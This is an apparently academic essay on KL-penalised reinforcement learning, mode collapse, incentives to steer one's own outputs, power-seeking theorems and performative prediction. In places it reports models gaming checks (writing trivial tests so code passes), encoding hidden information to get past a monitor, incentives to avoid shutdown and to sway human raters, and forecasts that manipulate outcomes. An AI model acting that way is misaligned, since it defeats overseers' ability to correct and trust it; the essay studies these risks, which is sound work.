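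$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$ and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each text keeps its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and the results are then rescaled.

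In the 70/30 example, let the reference model match the data. A has an expected reward of 0.7 and B of 0.3.

| $\beta$ | Best probability of A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.611 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.700 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every text with a nonzero reference probability keeps some probability. That is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use "collapse" for a distribution that gives high probability to only some of the high-reward texts. They describe 0.001 as a common value of $\beta$. At that value, if two texts have equal reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1,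 the one with the higher reward is $e^{100}$ times as probable, so the other would almost certainly never appear in a sample.

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the intended objective, which some popular implementations only approximate. Engineers can't sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the divergence from samples. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, the estimate goes directly into the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the resulting gradient is biased because it leaves out how the parameters affect which texts the model samples. With the simplest estimator, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, the expected gradient of the penalty is zero, so on average the penalty doesn't pull the model towards the reference. The same estimator gives the correct gradient when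 engineers subtract it from the reward instead.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret $\pi^*$ as the result of Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training the network to approximate $\pi^*$ is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. This explains why the penalty preserves fluency. If ungrammatical texts are very improbable under the prior, only a large reward can make them common.

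In the Bayesian analogy, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 is equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times, since $e^{r/0.1}=(e^{r})^{10}$. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the weight of the evidence comes from a model of how it arose, but here an engineer chooses it by setting $\beta$, so the posterior may be far more confident than the reward justifies.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that equally rewarded answers keep their reference ratio at every positive $\beta$, so the update doesn't favour good answers that are rare in the reference model. Suppose a base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.09, another correct answer 0.01, and wrong answers 0.90. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives the correct answers probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. The rarer answer is ten times as common as before, but the ratio between the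 two is still nine to one. The penalty determines this ratio, because without it any split between the two correct answers would be equally good.

A rarer answer can become more probable than a common one only if its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two peaks. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less probable under the reference model. The formula predicts that the higher-reward peak becomes the more probable one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

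### The target or the divergence

As derived above, maximising reward means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the reverse divergence. A limited model trained this way tends to drop the smaller clusters in its target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blames this direction of the divergence for collapse in reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because a flexible enough model reaches $\pi^*$ in either direction, so the optimum has a single peak if $\pi^*$ does.

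The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* fits the second explanation better. It treats GRPO as having no bonus for variety, so the target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Minimising either divergence towards that target would produce collapse. The paper's proposed remedy, DMPO, samples a group of responses and pulls the model's relative probabilities within the group towards a distribution that gives higher-reward responses more probability. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. But DMPO uses both a broader target and a different measure of distance, and its final loss is a squared error, so we can't tell from this result which change mattered.

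Reversing the direction of the penalty isn't enough either. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ as $\beta\pi_0(x)/(\Lambda-r(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 70/30 example, A's probability is 0.771 at $\beta=1$ and 0.937 at $\beta=0.1$. The second figure is below 0.992, but A's probability still approaches 1 as $\beta$ falls. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference ratio.

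The direction of the divergence may still matter in practice, because a network can't represent every distribution over long texts and training stops before it reaches the optimum. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternative divergences as a way to preserve variety. But the proofs of GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the divergence can't fully preserve variety if the target distribution is already too narrow.

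### Collapse during training

The penalised optimum would keep the two correct answers at nine to one, but training can push them further apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model with one adjustable score for each outcome, converted into probabilities by the softmax function. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps, the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

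$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, its reward minus the current average reward. In the example with two correct answers, the average reward starts at 0.1, so both have an advantage of 0.9. The common answer has an update of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and the rare one 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The gap between them therefore widens even though they earn the same reward and the model explores perfectly. The model samples the common answer more often, so that answer gets credit more often.

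Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as exponential and inevitable, a stronger claim than their theorem supports. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages of both correct answers approach zero, and the drift slows. If every outcome earned the same reward from the start, all advantages would be zero and the distribution would not change. In the 70/30 example, the ratio of A to B eventually grows in proportion to training time rather than exponentially.

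They also state that the equation holds with or without KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. However, a KL penalty adds a term to the objective that can stop the drift. With exact gradients and $\beta=1$, the 70/30 example would settle at 0.777.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this kind of drift can matter. They rewarded a language model equally for answering "1" or "2" and applied KL penalties of various strengths. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred. The optimum under the penalty would have kept the base model's ratio of "1" to "2", so these runs either started from a very lopsided ratio or went beyond the optimum.

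### Aiming for a spread of good answers

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the model's probability of that outcome, which removes the advantage common outcomes have. They treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, and the model settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the update for A's score is $0.7-p$, the same as in prediction, and the model returns to 0.7. The method uses reinforcement learning software, but it matches a distribution, because the divided reward has the same form as the weight $P(x)/\pi_\theta(x)$ in distributional policy gradients.

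On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good peaks, GRPO concentrated on one peak, while the new method found all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the reduction was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The practical version estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. When every response in a group is different, which is usual for long free-form text, they all get the same estimate and the correction has no effect.

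GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks one good answer that is common under the reference model and raises the rewards of rarer good answers enough to make them equally probable at the optimum. For the correct answers with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the rarer one gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log 9$, or about 0.22, at $\beta=0.1$, and the optimum then gives each about half of the probability. In their test on the task with "1" and "2", many runs produced the two answers about equally often. This is an improvement only if rare answers deserve the extra probability. A rare answer with a high reward may be original, or it may be a strange answer that a faulty checker accepted.

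Other methods specify a distribution and train the policy towards it:

- *FlowRL* (2025) adapts generative flow networks, models that learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward. It minimises the reverse divergence because one can sample from the policy but not from the target.
- *GFlowRL* (2026) estimates the normalising constant from groups of samples, since the separate network that FlowRL trains for this purpose became unstable with very large models.
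- *MaD-RL* (2026) starts with a desired distribution over categories of answer and converts the forward or reverse divergence from it into a reward.

Training toward a broad target distribution can still produce a narrow one. In the grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL concentrated on one of the four peaks, as GRPO did.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong frame

Korbak, Perez and Buckley concluded that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They observed that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term. Generative Distributional Control minimises a forward divergence to a chosen target. It isn't equivalent to reward maximisation, yet it gave results comparable to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They inferred that the divergence accounts for the success of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

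*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a special case of distribution matching. A target distribution can also specify, for example, that half of a model's texts should mention women. A reward fixed in advance for each text can't express this, because whether another text should mention women depends on what else the model writes.

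Matching a distribution prevents collapse only if the target is broad. At $\beta=0.1$, the 70/30 model puts 99.2% of its probability on A, which one can call either successful inference or near-complete collapse. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, engineers may want that concentration. The Bayesian account also doesn't cover how training reaches the optimum, including the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, and Korbak and colleagues themselves say that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

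Distribution matching also needs methods from reinforcement learning. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that adding a baseline, one such method, made distributional policy gradients more stable and sample-efficient. The Bayesian formula works neatly for text when the model chooses every token. If a search engine or a user writes part of the text, the model can adjust only its own part. Russo similarly points out that some successes come from good luck in the environment, which a policy can't reproduce by imitating the actions.

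The distributional description is the better guide to which outputs a fully trained model would produce, so Korbak's conclusion is sound to that extent. But reward maximisation still differs from the simulation objective. In the station task, the optimal probability of writing B after A rises from 0.2 in the base model to 0.32 at $\beta=1$ and to more than 0.999 at $\beta=0.1$, solely because of the text that can follow B.

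## Why being scored on one's own outputs creates a reason to steer

In the station task, training made the model write B because of the text that could follow it. The same effect appears when the reward is a log probability taken from the data, as a two-token example shows. The effect therefore doesn't require a prize like the one for reaching D, which has no counterpart in log loss.

### Two ways to use the same probabilities

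Suppose that every text in a corpus has two tokens. Half of the texts read "L X", a quarter read "R Y" and a quarter read "R Z". The second token is therefore always X after L, but is equally likely to be Y or Z after R.

A predictor does best on this corpus by matching these frequencies. Its loss on the first token is then log 2, or 0.693 nats. Its loss on the second token is zero after L and 0.693 after R, which averages 0.347. The total is 1.040 nats, the entropy of the corpus.

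The second token is easier to predict after L, so the predictor would have a lower loss if more texts began with L, but its forecasts can't change how many do. If it gives L a probability of 0.99, half of the texts still begin with R, and the average loss on the second token is still 0.347. Only the average loss on the first token changes, from 0.693 to 2.308.

Now suppose the model writes both tokens itself. For each token, it receives a reward equal to the token's log probability in the corpus, given its context.

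| Text | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L X | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| R Y | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.386 |
| R Z | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.386 |

If the model writes L with probability $p$ and writes only texts that appear in the corpus, its expected reward is $-1.386+0.693p$. The best policy writes "L X" every time and gets −0.693, while a model that matches the corpus gets −1.040 on average.

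Both versions average the logarithm of a probability over texts. In prediction, the model assigns probabilities to texts from the corpus. When the model writes, its own texts are scored by their probability under the corpus distribution so, unlike in prediction, it can affect which context it faces next.

L and R earn the same immediate reward, so L's entire advantage comes from the second token. Steering here means choosing an output for its effect on what comes later. This doesn't require the network to plan, because L gains probability as a result of texts that begin with it earning more reward.

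### What an entropy bonus changes

The preference for L disappears if the model also earns a bonus equal to the entropy of its own distribution. With $P$ for the corpus and $Q$ for the model, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log P(x)]+H(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

This is the negative of the reverse divergence from the previous section, and its maximum is zero, at $Q=P$. A model that matches the corpus has a reward of −1.040 and an entropy of 1.040, which sum to zero. A model that always writes "L X" has zero entropy, so its total is just its reward, −0.693.

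After R, a model that divides its probability evenly between Y and Z loses 0.693 in reward and gains 0.693 in entropy. After L, both amounts are zero. The two contexts therefore have the same value, so the entropy bonus for the first token makes an even split between L and R the best choice.

This depends on the weight of the bonus and on how well the model handles each context. If the weight is $\beta$, the best distribution is proportional to $P(x)^{1/\beta}$, so at $\beta=0.5$ the model writes L two-thirds of the time. Now suppose that a limited network writes Y 90% of the time after R and can't be trained to do otherwise. Even at $\beta=1$, the context R is then worth −0.368, and the best probability of L rises to 0.59, because the model gains by avoiding a context it handles badly. A predictor with the same weakness would still do best by giving L a probability of 0.5, because the corpus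 still supplies texts that begin with R.

### Tracing paths from output to score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition for a reason to steer. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which points stand for decisions, utilities (the quantities the decision-maker is supposed to raise) and other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision marks information available to the decision-maker at the time, and every other arrow runs from a cause to an effect.

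Take a variable $X$, such as the context for the next token, and ask whether the choice of output would matter if it affected only $X$. Let $U$ be the total utility under an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would give it, while the output itself and all its other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on $X$ as the case where

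$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

for every optimal policy, with $o$ standing for the information available at the time.

They prove that, for a given diagram, some choice of numbers creates such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

In a causal diagram of pretraining, arrows run from the writer to the first token and from the first token to the second. Each real token and each forecast has an arrow to the loss at its position. Forecasts have no other outgoing arrows, so a forecast cannot affect a score by changing the text. The predictor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the text.

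When the model writes, arrows run from its first token to the first reward and to the context for the second token, and from that context to the second reward. In the example above, the total reward is −0.693 under the best policy, but it would be −1.386 if the context were R and the first token's own reward stayed the same, so the model has an incentive to influence the context. With the entropy bonus at full weight, the chain of arrows remains, but a model that matches the corpus gets the same value from both contexts, so the incentive vanishes.

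Affecting a variable doesn't require an incentive to control it. Training a predictor heats a data centre, and a better predictor may take more training and produce more heat, but the heat doesn't affect the loss. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that all optimal policies may affect a variable in the same way even when there is no such incentive. They add that their results don't measure how strong an incentive is. The theorem covers a single decision, so applying it to a longer text means treating the policy for later tokens as fixed.

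One example of a harmful incentive is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system has a reason to influence those opinions. It might, for instance, show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. One proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' original preferences. Showing a post can't change those original preferences, just as a prediction can't change the training text it is scored against. The fix fails if the preference model already reflects the effect of earlier posts.

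The diagram must also cover the whole training process. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, for example by driving some users away. They added meta-learning to a toy recommender, so that an outer training loop adjusted how an inner one learned. Strong meta-learners then improved their scores by changing their inputs. A diagram of the inner loop alone would not have shown this. The claim that a predictor has no path to its data must therefore cover everything that selects its parameters, including any procedure that picks models by their performance after release. A path can also appear when people read a forecast and act on it (see the next section).

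### Why many rewards favour the same steps

Favouring L over R is harmless, but AI safety researchers worry that many different rewards would favour the same intermediate steps, some of them dangerous. An agent rewarded for proving theorems and one rewarded for selling insurance would both do worse if somebody switched them off, and both would benefit from more money and computers. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits the hypothesis to Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, who argued for it informally.

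Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by counting reward functions. In a small example, an agent has two moves. One leads to a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to any of three other states and stay there. Its score is its average reward per step over a very long run, so only the state it ends in matters.

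Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest reward falls on a state beyond the junction, so going to the junction is optimal in three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are. In the general proof, exchanging the rewards of matching states turns every reward function that makes the smaller set of options best into one that makes the larger set best, so at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this bound from one half to three-quarters in an example with the same structure. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for the character in Pac-Man to die immediately.

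The theorems require a symmetry that many real environments lack. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the condition, the two moves must lead into regions that the agent won't otherwise reach, and the larger region must contain a copy of the smaller one. The result then holds however much the agent discounts later rewards.

A more serious limit is that "tend" refers to a share of all the rearrangements of a reward function, and engineers don't pick rearrangements at random. When a language model writes the marker that ends a text, only one finished text is possible, while writing anything else leaves a vast number possible. It is therefore optimal to keep writing under most assignments of rewards to finished texts. An engineer who rewards short, correct answers has chosen one of the exceptions. The L/R task is another exception, since the best policy there writes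 L, which has one possible continuation, rather than R, which has two. A reward on trajectories always makes steering possible, but the particular reward determines whether the agent steers towards more options or fewer.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner later extended the theory to learned policies, but neither version shows that a given network will seek power. They show only that if training optimises hard for a reward on trajectories, and the reward doesn't specifically favour being switched off, then the best policy usually keeps options open. The argument doesn't apply to pretraining, because every policy receives the same contexts in the same proportions, and no forecast leaves more of them open than another.

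### Separating the target from the horizon

Janus argued that prediction creates no such incentives because it scores actions directly instead of by their consequences. This explanation combines two properties that can occur separately. The first is the source of the standard, which may be a target from the data or a scorer's assessment of the model's output. The second is the horizon, meaning how many steps of an output's consequences count towards its score.

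| | Only the current step counts | Later steps count too |
|---|---|---|
| **Data supply the target** | Next-token prediction | Log loss on whole texts |
| **A scorer assesses the model's own output** | One-step reward; image GANs | Reward on trajectories; a GAN that converses |

In the top row the horizon makes no difference. By the chain rule, the two entries are the same objective.

In the bottom row, the horizon matters a great deal. Suppose each token in the L/R task earns credit only for its own reward. L and R then both earn −0.693, so there is no reason to prefer L. There is also no reason to prefer an even split, because every division between L and R scores equally well, and any small imbalance in the corpus would bring back the collapse described earlier. A short horizon thus removes the reason to steer towards easier contexts, but the tendency to pick the highest-scoring output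 remains.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the current reward plus the expected value of later ones,

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the sum and puts an overseer's approval in its place:

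$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the L/R task, an overseer who noticed that L makes the next token easier to predict could approve of it, and the model would again write L. But the preference for L would now come from the overseer's judgement in advance, rather than from what happened to increase reward in training.

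Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has a control incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it, on its current state, reward and approval but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive on all of them. They also tested MONA on a model that writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The tests earn reward if they are correct, even if they are too easy. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but scored low on good hidden tests. Over ten training runs for each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

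The proof and the experiments leave several problems unsolved. The agent still has a reason to influence the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. It can also still earn reward for a single bad output, such as an answer that flatters the user. In one of the experiments, multi-step cheating could return when the approval depended on the observed results of an action, which puts the missing arrows back. A "step" here runs until the next reward or response from the environment, so one step can be a whole program. Within that program, early tokens still gain or lose probability according to what comes after them.

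Generative adversarial networks can steer within a single step. Janus's example is a network that draws anime characters and always puts them in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the discriminator, the network trained to detect fakes, would spot bad ones. Only the generator's own drawing is scored, so an easier pose raises the score. The limited network avoided difficulty in the same way when it wrote L 59% of the time. A model trained with log loss on the same drawings would be penalised for every real hand it predicted badly, and hiding hands in its own drawings wouldn't change that. A generator that drew perfect hands would have no reason to hide them. Janus suggested that a text version might steer conversations away from topics that could reveal it isn't human, which would move it into the right-hand column of the table.

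Either property is therefore enough to stop a model from gaining by arranging its later contexts, but only a fixed target from the data also removes the reason to influence whoever does the scoring. This makes the source of the target the more important half of Janus's phrase for ordinary pretraining, where the corpus is already fixed.

### When the target is fixed but the reasoning is free

Several methods from 2025 combine a target from the data with a reward on text the model writes. Dong and colleagues have the model make eight attempts at predicting each next token, reasoning before it answers, and give each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the token in the data and 0 otherwise.

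The diagram for this has one new chain, which runs from the reasoning, through the context it creates, to the prediction and the reward. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its own reasoning. It has no such incentive on the corpus, because the next exercise begins from the real text whatever the model wrote. Dong and colleagues argue that checking against the real token leaves little room for reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward for behaviour the designers didn't want. They are right as far as tampering with the answer is concerned.

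The reward does change what counts as a good prediction, because it is the improper score from the previous section, under which the best final answer is always the most likely token. A KL penalty might have preserved some variety, but training didn't use one. On a held-out set of competition mathematics, the trained model predicted the right next token at the hardest positions 23.75% of the time, compared with 20.43% for the starting model without reasoning. When the starting model reasoned first, it was right only 1.41% of the time, so training had to teach it how to reason towards a token. These figures measure how often the top choice is right, which is what the reward favours, and not whether the model's probabilities still match the data.

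*RLP* keeps a logarithmic score. The model writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$, and the reward for the thought is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is the forecast of a slowly updated copy of the network that doesn't get the thought. If the copy gives "noon" a probability of 0.25 and a thought raises it to 0.5, the thought earns log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over the data, the reward for a thought equals the reduction in log loss that it brings about. A thought that talks the model into giving A 0.99 when the true figure is 0.70 therefore earns less than one that leaves the forecast at 0.70. Under the reward of Dong and colleagues, the overconfident thought would do no harm.

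A model rewarded for predicting better than a copy of itself could seemingly raise its reward by making the copy worse. *RLP* gives the prevention of reward hacking as one reason for updating the copy slowly, but its update rule also appears to block this strategy. The method samples several thoughts for each context and subtracts from each thought's reward the average reward of the others. The copy's prediction is the same for every thought, so it cancels, and the adjusted rewards depend only on how probable each thought makes the real token. If that token is "noon" and two thoughts give it probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the adjusted rewards are −0.693 and 0.693, whether the copy gave it a probability of 0.25 or 0.01.

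The method made a small model better at solving problems. After training on ordinary pretraining text, the model averaged 36.0 on a set of mathematics and science tests, while a version that continued with plain next-token prediction on the same tokens averaged 30.9. After identical post-training, the averages were 42.5 and 39.9. The method trained only the model's thoughts, so the gain came from what the model learned to write in them.

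Neither reward requires the reasoning to be readable or true, so a private shorthand gets full credit if it helps predict the next token. There is at least no reward for hiding anything, unlike in another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where a model reviewing loan applications learned to encode an applicant's nationality to get past a monitor. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) adds a further pressure by rewarding concise reasoning as well as correct predictions. It applies reinforcement learning only to the few tokens in a text that matter most for reasoning, where the model can gain by choosing its own context, and trains on the rest with ordinary next-token prediction.

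### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, sees the lack of steering as a defect. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that next-token prediction is not a real goal because "It doesn't change the world." He and Janus agree that predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

Sutton started from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system with a goal can act, see what happens and learn which actions were right. Sutton argued that a language model instead learns what a person did in a situation, with the implication that it should do the same, and that nothing in its training defines a better or worse action. He also denied that it predicts the world in any substantive sense, because it predicts what somebody would say and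 doesn't adjust its parameters when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

The last point is true of most deployed models, but it concerns when they learn, not which objective they learn from. The claim about prediction is harder to accept for base models. A transcript contains both sides of a conversation, so pretraining scores the model on both remarks and the replies to them, and the model learns something about how people respond to what others say. But it learns this from other people's remarks, and the example of the two boxes showed that a model can make errors when it treats its own choices as if an informed expert had made them.

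Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. This has a mathematical basis. *Diversity or Precision?* treats next-token prediction as a decision process with a built-in reward, and cross-entropy (expected log loss) as a special case. Distributional policy gradients reproduce the log loss update from the model's own samples. But the equivalence of the updates doesn't give the predictor a reason to steer. The model can't raise the average of the weights that replace the reward in distributional policy gradients, and in pretraining the next episode starts from the author's token whatever the model predicted.

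Patel's stronger reply was that reinforcement learning had trained models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody could have reached that standard by reinforcement learning from scratch. A model that never produces a correct proof gets no reward to learn from, and imitating people makes correct proofs likely enough to find. Sutton had already rejected this argument, saying that a prior has to be a first estimate of some truth and that the framework of language models contains no truth about what to do. The models' success counts against that as a practical claim, since human text evidently contains information about which actions will later earn reward. It does not settle Sutton's forecast that systems that learn from experience alone will eventually overtake those that begin with human data. Patel also expects something like this, and cites AlphaZero,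 which learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started with them.

Commenters in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, questioned the definition instead. One said the goals needn't belong to the intelligent system, since an intelligent servant can pursue someone else's. Another argued that a system that only minimises prediction error still learns powerful abstractions, because it has to compress its data. If either is right, a system can have much of what people value in intelligence without having a goal in Sutton's sense.

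Sutton and Janus can both be right about prediction, because Sutton asks what makes a system capable and Janus asks what its training gives it a reason to do. But their answers conflict in the design of new systems. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon keeps their agents from learning brilliant strategies that no overseer understands, as well as harmful ones. They compare the brilliant strategies to the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An agent finds moves like that by learning from the outcomes of its actions, and the same causal path from action to outcome to score gives it a reason to steer.

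## What happens when predictions influence what they predict

Forecasts made during pretraining can't change the corpus, but many other forecasts change what happens next. A bank that expects a borrower to default will charge more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Traffic predictions lead drivers to take other roads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts.

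They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $Z$, there are now two definitions of the best model:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

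The performatively optimal model, $\theta_{\text{PO}}$, has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. The performatively stable model, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, has the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data that $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ brings about, so retraining on those data would return the same model. If predictions don't influence the data, the two models are the same. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes two ways to do well at performative prediction. A model can forecast the outcomes better, which is the only way in ordinary supervised learning, or it can make the outcomes easier to forecast.

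### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run becomes

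$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right).$$

The last column below gives the expected loss under the quadratic rule.

| Published forecast | Actual probability | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 0.30 | 0.246 | 0.377 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.180 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.108 |

A forecast $p$ is a fixed point if $f(p)=p$, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty, since readers can't rely on a forecast that publication makes wrong. Here three forecasts meet the standard, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, although the bank's customers would prefer 0.1.

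An AI that chose its forecast to minimise expected quadratic loss would announce a run as certain rather than publish any of the three fixed points. The resulting panic would raise the actual probability to 0.946, so the forecast would be slightly wrong but have a much lower loss than any fixed point. Under log loss, a forecast of certainty would incur an infinite loss if the bank survived. The best report is then about 0.97, which makes the actual probability about 0.94.

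### Why an inaccurate report can score best

With $q$ for the actual probability, the expected quadratic loss on two outcomes is

$$2q(1-q)+2(p-q)^2.$$

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second penalises inaccuracy. An ordinary forecaster cannot change the first term, but one whose predictions influence the outcome can reduce it by pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1.

In a version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, announcing a prediction $p$ makes the actual probability $q=0.6+s(p-0.6)$, where $s$ measures the strength of the influence. For $s$ below 1, the only fixed point is $p=0.6$, with a loss of 0.480.

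| Influence $s$ | Best report | Actual probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.479 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.464 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.400 |

At $s=0.2$ the forecaster gains very little by exaggerating. At $s=0.4$ the best report is 12 percentage points too high, and at $s=0.5$ it is 100%, even though the event happens only 80% of the time.

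Other proper rules have the same problem. Let $G$ be the convex function that defines the rule, now written as a function of the probability of the first outcome. The expected score then changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}S(p,f(p))=G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)+f'(p)\,G'(p).$$

The first term pulls the report towards the true probability, and the second is the gain from changing that probability. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if the second is zero too. This happens only if the forecast has no influence at that point or $G$ is flat there, as the quadratic rule's $G$ is at 0.5. Otherwise, a small exaggeration brings almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from moving the outcome grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

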